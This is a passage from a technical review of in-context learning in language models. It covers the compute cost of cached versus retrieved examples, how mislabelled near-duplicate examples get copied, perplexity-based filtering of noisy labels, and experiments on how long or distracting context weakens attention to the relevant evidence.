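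Like a table model, a language model can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the stored key and value vectors, which is called prefix caching. Each token attends only to those before it, so the vectors stay valid for every prompt that starts the same way. Prefix caching rarely helps with retrieved examples, because even when two queries share an example, the model can reuse its vectors only if everything before it in the prompt is also the same.

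Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, estimate the cost from the number of attention scores. A retrieved prompt of n tokens costs about n² for each query. With c tokens already cached and t tokens in the query, the cost is

$$ct + t^2$$

If the program adds s tokens of retrieved examples after the cached ones, the cost is

$$c(s+t) + (s+t)^2$$

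Suppose each customer message takes 25 tokens. The table leaves out the one-time cost of processing the fixed set.

| Context | New tokens per query | Attention scores per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nearest | 25,025 | 626 million |
| 980 fixed and 20 nearest | 525 | 13 million |
| 1,000 fixed | 25 | 0.6 million |
| 20 nearest | 525 | 0.3 million |

Retrieving 1,000 examples for every query takes about 1,000 times as much attention computation as reusing a fixed set. Retrieving 20 requires the fewest attention scores, but the model must process 21 times as many new tokens as with the fixed set. Computation outside attention grows with the number of new tokens.

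Golchin and colleagues tested the mixed approach on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50 to 200 examples on four tasks. Each prompt had 20 near examples after a larger fixed set. The mixed approach matched full retrieval where retrieval did best, and beat it on some tasks. By their formulas, it used about half as much computation as full retrieval with 50 examples and about a tenth as much with 200.

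Mixing near and random examples can also work when similarity alone is a poor way to choose them. On a task about choosing software tools, examples selected by similarity were no better than no examples, while random ones helped. A random set with 20 near examples added still did better than the random set alone. On questions sorted into 50 types, selecting by similarity worked well but hardly improved beyond 50 examples, whereas random sets were still improving at 200.

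Golchin and colleagues also tried a pool of only 100 examples. They compared a prompt containing the whole pool with 100-example prompts in which some examples were chosen by similarity and the rest at random or from clusters. With the best proportions, the mixed prompts did about 3% to 6% better. These prompts could include the same example twice, so giving near examples extra space seems to have helped more than including every example.

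In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a fixed set of examples to represent the whole pool, rather than choosing it at random. They first trained a small model to learn a few artificial embeddings that stand in for the examples, and recorded how each example would change those embeddings during training. They then picked a set whose average effect was close to that of the entire pool. With 4 to 128 examples on nine datasets, these sets beat random ones by about 4% on two large open models and about 2% on five commercial models.

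Even with caching, long prompts require extra computation, because every new token still attends to the whole fixed set of examples. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be better than prompting with 1,000 when minimizing the computation for each prediction matters most. On most of their datasets, the highest accuracy came from fine-tuning on far more examples than would fit in the prompt.

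### What researchers have tested on models from 2026

The tests of near examples on 2026 models used very short prompts. Junrui Zhang and colleagues used three examples in their comparison on Gemma 4. Song and colleagues used four with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, and found small gains from using a trained judge to choose among near examples.

Papers from 2026 often test older models. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the best number of random examples for the same task varied by model, from none for Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B to eight for GPT-4o-mini. Two examples raised the F1 score by 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it by 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which used a Mistral model, reports that retrieved examples beat random ones by a wide margin on a classification task at every number of examples tried.

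The evidence that retrieval matters less in long prompts comes from Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and early versions of Gemini. The exceptions on translation and biomedical text were found only with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the experiment with blocks used only Llama-2. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with up to 128 worked solutions, but they varied only the number and order of the solutions. The finding that similar solutions do worse therefore comes from smaller and older models.

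The decline beyond 10 to 30 examples in Flan-PaLM 2 and the first Gemini is a poor guide to current models, since Gemini 1.5 Pro already handled far longer prompts. How much nearness matters to current models is less clear. Stronger models may need fewer examples to learn a list of labels, as the early levelling-off in Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests. Retrieval would then help less with classification, but it might still help as much when the nearest example contains a term or fact that the model doesn't know.

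## Wrong labels and copied answers among close neighbours

Nearness also has a drawback when some of the examples have wrong answers, which is called label noise. In a company's files, an employee may have put a message under the wrong department, or a program may have guessed the labels for a whole batch. Label noise differs from irrelevant text, which takes up room and attention but doesn't attach a wrong answer to an input like the query.

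A wrong label does the most damage when it is on an example close to the query, because close examples have the most influence. In the customer prompt at the start, softmax gave the message about a double charge a weight of 0.67. If that message had been mislabelled "delivery", the weighted labels would be 91% delivery and 9% technical, with nothing for billing.

### When neighbours cancel each other's errors

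Suppose there are two possible labels, and the query's neighbours should all have the same label as the query. Each neighbour's label is wrong with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. Copying the nearest label then gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. A majority vote of three neighbours fails only if at least two labels are wrong, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

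With five neighbours, the probability is about 0.06. But errors in the labels of near-duplicates are often not independent. If an employee files ten similar complaints together, one wrong decision makes all ten labels wrong, so a vote among them is no more reliable than a single label. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which one decision covers all the neighbours half the time.

| Neighbours voting | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
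|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| 9 | 2% | 11% | 20% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 10% | 20% |

In the intermediate case, no number of neighbours brings the error below 10%. Numerical labels have the same problem. If the errors of m labels have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

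independent labels. The best window on the earlier curve averaged 62 labels. With a correlation of just 0.1, those 62 would be worth about 9. Retrieval makes shared errors more likely, since it tends to fill the prompt with near-duplicates.

With more than two labels, it also matters whether the wrong labels are the same. Suppose two of five neighbours have the right label. That label still wins with two votes if the other three each have a different wrong label, but it loses if all three have the same wrong one.

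Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels on Jev and other models that output a probability for each option. The prompts included examples from the 20 nearest in a labelled pool, with at most three per label in most tasks. Jev lost about 13 points more when mislabelled examples all had the same wrong label than when the wrong labels varied. Deleting examples did 13.1 points less damage than mislabelling them, so most of the harm came from the false evidence rather than the loss of true evidence.

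Bodner also gave 30% of the pool wrong labels that were easy to confuse with the right ones. This lowered Jev's accuracy by 7.0 points and that of six other decision models by 12.6 points on average. Four of those six did worse than with no examples. Accuracy also fell for a chat version of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which Bodner tested on one dataset. With 10% of labels wrong, including examples still raised Jev's accuracy by 8.1 points.

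The extreme case is a prompt in which every example has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small language models eight examples and asked them whether short descriptions were of a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", six models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. For one instruction-tuned model, the usual chat format made the effect much smaller.

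In one of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers encoded the right answer almost every time, but the later layers overrode it, and the model gave the examples' wrong label instead.

### The copying effect

A model that receives a very similar example may repeat its label, even when that label is wrong. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) calls this the copying effect. One query was a review that described a music player as cool but not worth the price, and the examples included another review that called a player not worth any price. The model answered "great" when that example was labelled "great" and "terrible" when it was labelled "terrible".

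One experiment put an exact copy of the query among the examples, with either the right label or a wrong one, and counted how often the model gave the copy's label.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The percentages for right labels overstate copying, because the models would often have given the right answer anyway. The wrong labels are a better test, and the models still repeated at least about three-quarters of them.

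The scoring method probably made copying easier. Lyu and colleagues scored each label by how probable the query's text was after it, rather than by how probable the label was after the query. If the prompt already contains the same text after "great", the model will give that text a higher probability after "great". The models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, are also old.

When near examples have unreliable labels, copying those labels can make a model less accurate than it would be with no examples. Lyu and colleagues wanted to build prompts without any labelled data, so they retrieved sentences similar to the query from a large collection of text and gave them random labels. On a set of product reviews, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 73.2% with no examples to 62.1%. To discourage copying, they then replaced each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the source text, which was on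 a similar subject but less close to the query. They also used synonyms as labels, such as "good" instead of "great". With both changes, accuracy rose to 80.1%, although the labels were still random.

A later experiment suggests that close examples help mainly through their labels. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models sort political texts into researchers' categories. On the two tasks where retrieved examples helped substantially, a simple vote among the labels of the same examples, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. When the team swapped pairs of labels on the retrieved examples, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", but kept the texts and their order the same, the models' answers moved towards the swapped labels. Written definitions of the categories weakened this effect but did not remove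 it.

A transformer can memorise a wrong label and still answer other queries correctly. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports on small transformers trained for classification, with up to 40% of the labels in the context flipped. In most settings, the transformers reproduced the wrong labels for the examples themselves but classified new queries correctly. A wrong label may therefore affect only queries very close to its example. This is still a problem when a retriever chooses the examples, because it selects those closest to the query.

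### Do the labels matter at all?

The copying effect seems to conflict with the early finding by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) that models do about as well with random labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they tested six language models, each with two scoring methods, on 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Scores typically fell by 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated text. With the usual scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The examples therefore seemed to help mainly by showing the type of input and the possible answers. GPT-J was an exception on classification, losing nearly 10 points when every label was wrong.

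Each prompt contained 16 examples drawn at random, so few were close to the query, which probably explains much of the conflict. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, GPT-J given random examples averaged 67.9% with correct labels and 67.4% with random labels, in line with Min and colleagues' result. But with the nearest examples, random labels did much worse than correct ones.

Model size also affects how much wrong labels change a model's answers. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels on tasks with two possible answers. Small models' accuracy barely changed, but text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's largest models at the time, fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. The original models'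 accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models' accuracy never fell clearly below chance.

Random labels and flipped labels test different abilities. Random labels on a two-way task contain no information, so a model does best to ignore them. If every label is flipped, the examples demonstrate a new rule, and a low score against the original labels may mean that the model has learned it. A model that is right 90.3% of the time would score 9.7% if it reversed all its answers, and text-davinci-002's score fell most of the way to that level. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) therefore counts the flipped answer as correct in its flipping tests. By that measure, every model it tested could learn the flipped rule on tasks that relied on information in the prompt.

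Flipped examples can stop a smaller model from following the original rule without teaching it the flipped one. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model eight labelled film reviews as examples. The model labelled 92.5% of new reviews correctly when the examples had correct labels, but only 47.4%, about what guessing would give, when the labels were flipped. A single flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. The strength of the model's prior knowledge probably matters as well. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* found that a language model needed far more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

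In the most direct test with retrieved examples, Milios and colleagues shuffled the labels among the examples. When models assigned one of 64 labels to requests to an assistant, shuffling reduced accuracy more than using less similar examples or hiding the meaning of the labels. The loss grew with the number of examples and was greater for larger models. Accuracy still stayed well above chance, probably because the label names helped.

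### Why larger models could be more sensitive to noise

A larger model may follow wrong labels more because it uses more of the information in the examples. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, derived this for linear rules and a single layer of linear attention. They measured the model's size by r, the number of directions in the input that its attention can use. After training, a small model uses only the directions in which inputs vary most, while a larger model also uses less important ones.

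For a model trained on long contexts, the expected squared error is about

$$A + \frac{(r+1)S + rA + r\sigma^2}{M}$$

where M is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the label noise. S is the part of the rule that lies in the directions the model uses, and A is the part it misses. Increasing r reduces A, because the model misses less of the rule. But each direction also has to be estimated from the noisy labels, which adds σ²/M to the error.

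If σ² is 1 and the prompt has 16 examples, label noise adds 0.31 to the error of a model with 5 directions and 1.25 to that of a model with 20. If the answer depends only on the first 5 directions, the other 15 don't improve the larger model's predictions. With 160 examples, both amounts of added error are a tenth as large.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 16 examples. As they predicted, the larger models did better with correct labels, and their performance fell more as the share of flipped labels rose. These results support the idea that larger models rely more on the labels. The tests don't directly check the prediction that more examples would remove the noise, because the noise in their formula is independent and averages zero, whereas the errors don't cancel out when every label is flipped.

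### Wrong answers in generated text

Wrong answers in the examples do more harm when the model has to write an answer instead of picking a label. In one test from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Llama-2-7B had to name the smallest unit of living things, and the prompt included a similar example about the smallest unit of an organ. When the example gave the right answer, "cells", the model also answered "cells". When the example's answer was "Earth" or "tissues", the model gave that same wrong answer.

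Gao and colleagues replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in six datasets. Some replacements came from a different task, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct outputs on GeoQuery, where the model translates geography questions into formal queries. The replacements in these tests came from a different task. The last column adds a filter that Gao and colleagues designed.

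| Wrong answers in the pool | Random examples | Nearest examples | Nearest, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 27.3 | 42.3 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 17.5 | 33.8 |
| 60% | 14.1 | 10.0 | 24.4 |

The nearest examples lost their advantage over random ones when 40% of the answers were wrong, and did worse at 60%. Plausible wrong answers did less damage. When 60% of the answers were wrong but plausible, the nearest examples still scored 34.9, against 26.3 for random ones, perhaps because a wrong query in the right format still shows the model what its output should look like.

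When some of the example answers were wrong, prompts with eight examples generally did worse than prompts with two. A model can't take a simple majority vote among free-text answers that all differ, and each wrong answer is another one it might copy. If 20% of the answers are wrong, two random examples include at least one wrong answer 36% of the time, and eight include at least one 83% of the time.

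Nearness also mattered when GPT-Neo classified film reviews and news topics. Noise barely affected its accuracy with random examples but clearly lowered it with the nearest ones.

### Comparing an example's perplexity with its neighbours'

The filter in the table is called local perplexity ranking. Language models tend to find a wrong answer more surprising than a right one, so a mislabelled example should have a higher perplexity. But perplexity also depends on the subject. A difficult maths problem with the right answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with a wrong one. Gao and colleagues therefore compare each example only with similar ones:

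1. A retriever chooses candidate examples for the query in the usual way.
2. For each candidate, the program finds the four most similar examples in the pool.
3. The language model computes the perplexity of all five, each with its answer.
4. If the candidate ranks in the upper part of the five, the program replaces it with its nearest neighbour from the lower part.

For example, if a candidate has a perplexity of 30 and its neighbours have 12, 14, 15 and 17, the program would replace it. It would keep a candidate on a more technical subject that also has a perplexity of 30 but whose neighbours have 33, 36, 41 and 45. A fixed limit of 20 would have excluded both.

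The filter helped in nearly every noisy setting. On science questions where 60% of the answers came from a different task, it raised the score with nearest examples from 29.3 to 48.1. With a clean pool, it sometimes lowered the score slightly because it also replaces some good examples.

Gao and colleagues also tried choosing the lowest-perplexity examples from a large candidate set, without comparing neighbours. This took about five times as long and did worse on clean or lightly corrupted pools, but somewhat better when 60% of the answers came from a different task. Local ranking needs most of the neighbours to have correct answers. On four datasets, its average benefit for nearest examples fell from 10 points with 60% of the answers wrong to 0.9 points with 90% wrong.

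It is likely to fail on shared errors for the same reason that a vote does. If a whole group of near-duplicates has the same wrong label, none of them stands out, and the replacement is wrong too.

Another remedy is to correct the labels instead of replacing the examples. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a small language model that reads all the retrieved examples together and outputs a corrected label for each. It needs some reliable labels to learn from, and in the experiments 10% of the training data had them. Checking labels by hand may help little unless the check is thorough. In Bodner's tests, auditing 10% of the pool recovered only about one point for Jev.

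### Where the wrong examples are, and how many there are

The position of a wrong example can also matter. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that wrong examples near the end of a prompt did more harm than earlier ones. However, the end is often the best place for the nearest example. In Milios and colleagues' tests on bank messages, LLaMA 7B was right 87.6% of the time with the nearest example last and 83.6% with it first. Putting the nearest example last may therefore give it the most influence even when it is mislabelled.

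*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) tested transformers trained to predict numerical functions. It found that adding noise to 10 of 39 examples significantly reduced the models' accuracy, regardless of where those examples were in the prompt.

Most of these tests used between 8 and 40 examples, and even Milios and colleagues' prompts for sorting requests had room for only about 110. If label errors are independent, hundreds of examples should largely cancel them out, unless the model copies the nearest example instead of spreading its attention over many. A good test would put random errors in 10% or 20% of the labels and increase the number of examples from 10 to 1,000, with the nearest example correct in some prompts and wrong in others.

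## How added context weakens the relevant evidence

Adding context to a prompt can make a model less accurate, even when every example in the prompt is correct. The relevant evidence is the part of the context that determines the answer. For the query about an unrecognised payment, this might be a single earlier message about card fraud.

Added context can weaken the evidence in three ways. Many irrelevant items can each take a little attention away from it (dilution), or a few items that resemble it can each take a lot (competition). Added text can also put an unusual distance between the evidence and the question, which can do harm even if the text itself gets no attention. Researchers disagree about how much each mechanism matters and whether length does harm by itself.

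### A hundred weak items and one strong rival

Suppose the evidence has an attention score of 5 and every other item has a score of 0. The evidence then gets about 148 times as much weight as any other item. With N other items, the evidence's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + N}$$

| Other items in the context | Evidence's share |
|---|---|
| 100 weak items | 0.60 |
| 1,000 weak items | 0.13 |
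| 10,000 weak items | 0.015 |
| 99 weak items and one rival that also scores 5 | 0.37 |

A single rival takes as much attention as 148 weak items.

Dilution may matter less than these shares suggest if the weak examples have different labels. Suppose 1,000 weak examples are spread evenly over the bank dataset's 77 labels. They give each label about 0.01 of the attention, so the evidence's label still leads easily with 0.14. Even with 10,000 weak examples, it gets about twice as much as any other label. A rival with a different label does more harm because its label gets as much attention as the evidence's. But this calculation covers only one attention head that averages labels, and later layers in a deep network may not be able to use such a faint signal.

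### How large the score gap must be

The formula also shows how far the evidence must outscore the other items to keep its share. If the gap is Δ and the share should stay at a, then

$$\Delta = \ln N + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The second term doesn't depend on N, so the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items. Each tenfold increase in N adds 2.3 points to the required gap.

Real scores vary, and some irrelevant items score high by chance. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analysed the highest of these scores. In their model, the evidence scores at most γ. The N distractors, or irrelevant items, have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the evidence gets less than a share ρ of the attention, accuracy is no better than a base rate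 $a_0$. The proof goes as follows:

1. A single distractor can push the evidence below the share ρ if its score reaches $b = \gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. When ρ is one half, b equals γ, so the distractor only has to match the evidence.
2. Each distractor stays below b with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. All N distractors stay below b with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$, which shrinks towards zero as N grows.
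4. Accuracy can therefore be at most

$$a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$$

Suppose ρ is one half, the base rate is zero, and the evidence scores 3 standard deviations above the average distractor. Accuracy is then at most 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and almost 0% with 10,000.

To avoid this, the evidence must outscore the highest distractor. The chance that a normal score exceeds t falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The highest of N scores is near the point where N times this chance equals 1, which is

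$$t = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The evidence's score must therefore grow at least in proportion to the square root of log N. The table compares this condition with the one for dilution, using a standard deviation of 1.

| Distractors | Gap for half the attention, if all distractors score 0 | Minimum gap for 90% accuracy in the extreme-value model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
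| 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.3 |

The extreme-value condition is weaker because it accounts for only the strongest distractor and ignores the attention the others receive, so in this model it is necessary but not sufficient. When scores are widely spread, a few high-scoring distractors receive most of the attention that goes to distractors. With 10,000 distractors, this happens when the standard deviation of the scores is above about 4.3. Below that, the many lower-scoring distractors matter more.

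Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions on two small language models, scoring each sentence based on how much attention it received. The scores were not exactly normally distributed, and with 100 sentences they were not independent. In Llama-3-8B, the highest score was still within 7% of the predicted value with 20, 50 and 100 distractors. In Gemma-3-4B, it was close to the predicted value with 20 and 100 distractors, but about 50% above it with 50 distractors.

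### Wrong answers from evidence the model can recite

A model might find the evidence in a long prompt and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this with short problems in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence, such as the facts of a maths problem, at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

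With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B perfectly recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Across the tasks and models, Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% even when the models could retrieve the evidence.

The researchers then tried to remove the distraction while keeping the length. They masked the inserted text so that Llama and Mistral 7B could not attend to it, but still counted the hidden tokens when numbering positions, which kept the evidence and question 30,000 positions apart. The table shows how many points each model lost.

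| Task | Llama, short prompt | Llama, points lost | Mistral, short prompt | Mistral, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| School maths | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

Dilution and competition can't explain these losses, because the hidden tokens received no attention, but distance could. To test this, Du and colleagues also put 30,000 tokens of whitespace at the start of the prompt and kept the evidence right beside the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

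Commercial models generally lost fewer points when whitespace separated the evidence from the question. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on maths and lost 3.9 on MMLU. A Claude model was an exception, losing 67.6 points on MMLU.

### Neutral text that costs almost nothing

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The task was to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and give the code. Liu kept the prompt length and the position of the evidence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. This text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (statements about codes for various nouns, in the same format as the evidence).

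| Surrounding text, 32,000 tokens | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, visible | 96% to 99% |
| Neutral text, masked | 48% to 54% |

Accuracy with competing text was only 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Masking random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same numbers visible did not lower it.

The neutral-text test went up to 32,000 tokens only for this model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Three other models lost almost nothing up to 4,000 tokens, and a fourth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at about 2,000.

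For each prompt, Yinuo Liu also measured the evidence's share of attention in eight heads that had attended strongly to it in a short prompt. Across five models and 126,473 trials, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the right answer's probability dropped, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. But the study measured attention without changing it, so something else could have lowered both the attention and the right answer's probability.

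### When a rival contradicts the evidence

Much of the damage in the competing condition came from statements that gave different codes for the same noun. Nothing in the prompt indicated which code was right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. A prompt of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average.

Statements in the same format about other nouns lowered accuracy much less than contradictions did. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more with competing statements contained a contradiction, so the study can't show how much statements about other nouns alone affect accuracy at those lengths.

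Ghaffari and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-3-4B with 50 distractors. Some were decoys worded exactly like the evidence but with a different number.

| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |

With only 15 trials per row, the results are close to what guessing among the identical statements would produce. They show how much contradictions matter, but give little indication of whether attention fails when the relevant evidence can be distinguished from competing statements.

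A fairer test used 300 records, totaling about 20,000 tokens, and a question with one clear answer, such as the name of a particular character's castle. With unrelated records, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were right every time. When every record named a different character's castle in the same format, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and its accuracy was based on 36 valid answers because many calls to the model failed. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even when it gave the wrong castle.

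Two nearly identical customer messages with different department labels in a prompt contradict each other, and no method of weighting them can recover the right label without more information. But if two similar messages describe different problems, a model with sharp enough attention can tell them apart by the detail that differs.

### Why the two sides disagree

Yinuo Liu objects mainly that the masking test creates an unnatural prompt. The evidence and question are tens of thousands of positions apart with nothing visible in between, a pattern that doesn't occur in training. In the code-finding task, this gap hurt performance far more than the text it replaced, so masking can't show how much ordinary length hurts performance.

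Whitespace is also a poor substitute for neutral text. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU was 59.1% with nothing added. With about 4,000 extra tokens, it was 57.5% for neutral text, 53.9% for masked text and 36.0% for whitespace. Long runs of spaces are probably rare in training data too. This weakens the test in which Du and colleagues put the evidence beside the question, because they used whitespace as padding.

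But these objections don't apply to their first experiment, which used visible, ordinary essays. Essays may distract a model more than random numbers do, but they don't contain competing answers to a maths problem. The losses were generally larger with essays than with whitespace.

The tasks also differ, since finding a code takes one step and solving a maths problem requires combining several facts. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model calculated that a variable equalled 100, then wrote that it could not solve the problem because the variable was unknown. In the earlier maths test, repeating a useful example eventually lowered accuracy, which also suggests that length can interfere with reasoning.

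Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning but does not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens. The two studies are therefore compatible if neutral text barely affects simple lookup but interferes with problems that take several steps. Researchers could test this directly by surrounding the same reasoning problems with visible neutral text at 8,000 to 30,000 tokens, keeping the evidence next to the question.

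*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test on larger models, comparing accuracy when a reasoning problem is at the end of the prompt and in the middle. With up to 64,000 tokens of neutral text, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed accuracy by at most 4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-v2-Flash, but a Qwen model lost 30 points. When the surrounding text was other unanswered problems, all five models lost 22 to 94 points. Across the tests, 76% of wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the other problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models often seem to have answered the wrong problem, as in the earlier test with retrieved maths solutions.

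Other recent work also finds that content matters more than length, though length may still play a part. *Back to the Question* (2026) replaced distracting images with black ones of the same size, keeping the token count the same. Across three models that process images and text, content accounted for 69% to 81% of the lost accuracy. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text did nearly all of its damage within about 50 tokens, and the damage was similar whether the text came before or after the question.

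Putting the relevant passage far from the question doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ghaffari and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B on 40 real questions with 20 passages each. The model answered 52.5% correctly when the relevant passage came first, farthest from the question, and 32.5% to 40% when it was in other positions. With the relevant passage kept first, increasing the number of passages from 10 to 30 made almost no difference.

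### Two thousand instances or twice as many tokens

Adding examples increases both the number of items and the number of tokens. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, separated these by asking models to process lists of 2 to 2,000 instances. One task was to count the positive reviews in a list. They used only instances that every model had classified correctly when each was presented alone.

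The 16 models included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their success rates fell gradually at first, then collapsed. No model succeeded more than 40% of the time with 1,000 instances, and all succeeded less than 20% of the time with 2,000.

Chen and colleagues then added irrelevant sentences to each instance, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates stayed about the same when the number of instances was unchanged. Overall, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of instances and −0.37 with length. Among prompts with equal numbers of instances, the correlation with length was between −0.05 and 0.12. They left the most expensive models out of these length tests to save money.

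Small classification errors could account for much of the collapse even if attention didn't weaken, because an answer counted as correct only if the total was exactly right. A model that classifies each review correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, has a 90% chance of getting 100 reviews all right, but only a 37% chance with 1,000. The total would be right more often than that, because some errors would cancel out.

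In-context learning usually tolerates more errors, since a model doesn't have to process every example correctly to label a new message. This may be why language models could keep improving with 1,000 or more examples in the earlier classification tests. The study's more relevant finding is that adding neutral words to each instance did little harm.

### Sharpening attention as the context grows

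If dilution is the problem, one remedy is to increase the scores as the context grows. Length-scaled softmax multiplies every score by s ln N, where s is a constant. For evidence that originally outscores N equal distractors by Δ, the share of attention becomes

$$\frac{N^{s\Delta}}{N^{s\Delta} + N} = \frac{1}{1 + N^{1 - s\Delta}}$$

If sΔ is greater than 1, the evidence's share rises with N. In the worked example, setting s to 0.217 leaves the scores unchanged with 100 distractors. The evidence's share is then 0.60 with 100 distractors, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.69 with 10,000. Ordinary softmax gives it 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. But if a rival has the same score as the evidence, multiplying both scores can't separate them, and the evidence never gets more than half. TabICLv2's attention, described earlier, also uses rescaling to counter dilution.

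*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a mild version on a network trained on 8,192 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, this version increased the scores by about 14%, which is enough to widen a gap of 8 points between two scores to 9.1 and so triple the ratio between their weights. The network needed no further training.

| Context length | Finding one value among several, ordinary | Finding one value among several, scaled | Following linked variables, ordinary | Following linked variables, scaled |
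|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 92% | 98% | 17% | 19% |
| 32,000 tokens | 4% | 97% | 5% | 18% |
| 64,000 tokens | 0% | 83% | 0% | 21% |
| 128,000 tokens | 0% | 48% | 0% | 6% |

This intervention changes attention and then measures the effect, which Yinuo Liu's study did not do. The result suggests that dilution caused most of the failure on the lookup task at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy improved much less on the multi-step task with linked variables. At 8,192 tokens, the ordinary network got 54% of those problems right.

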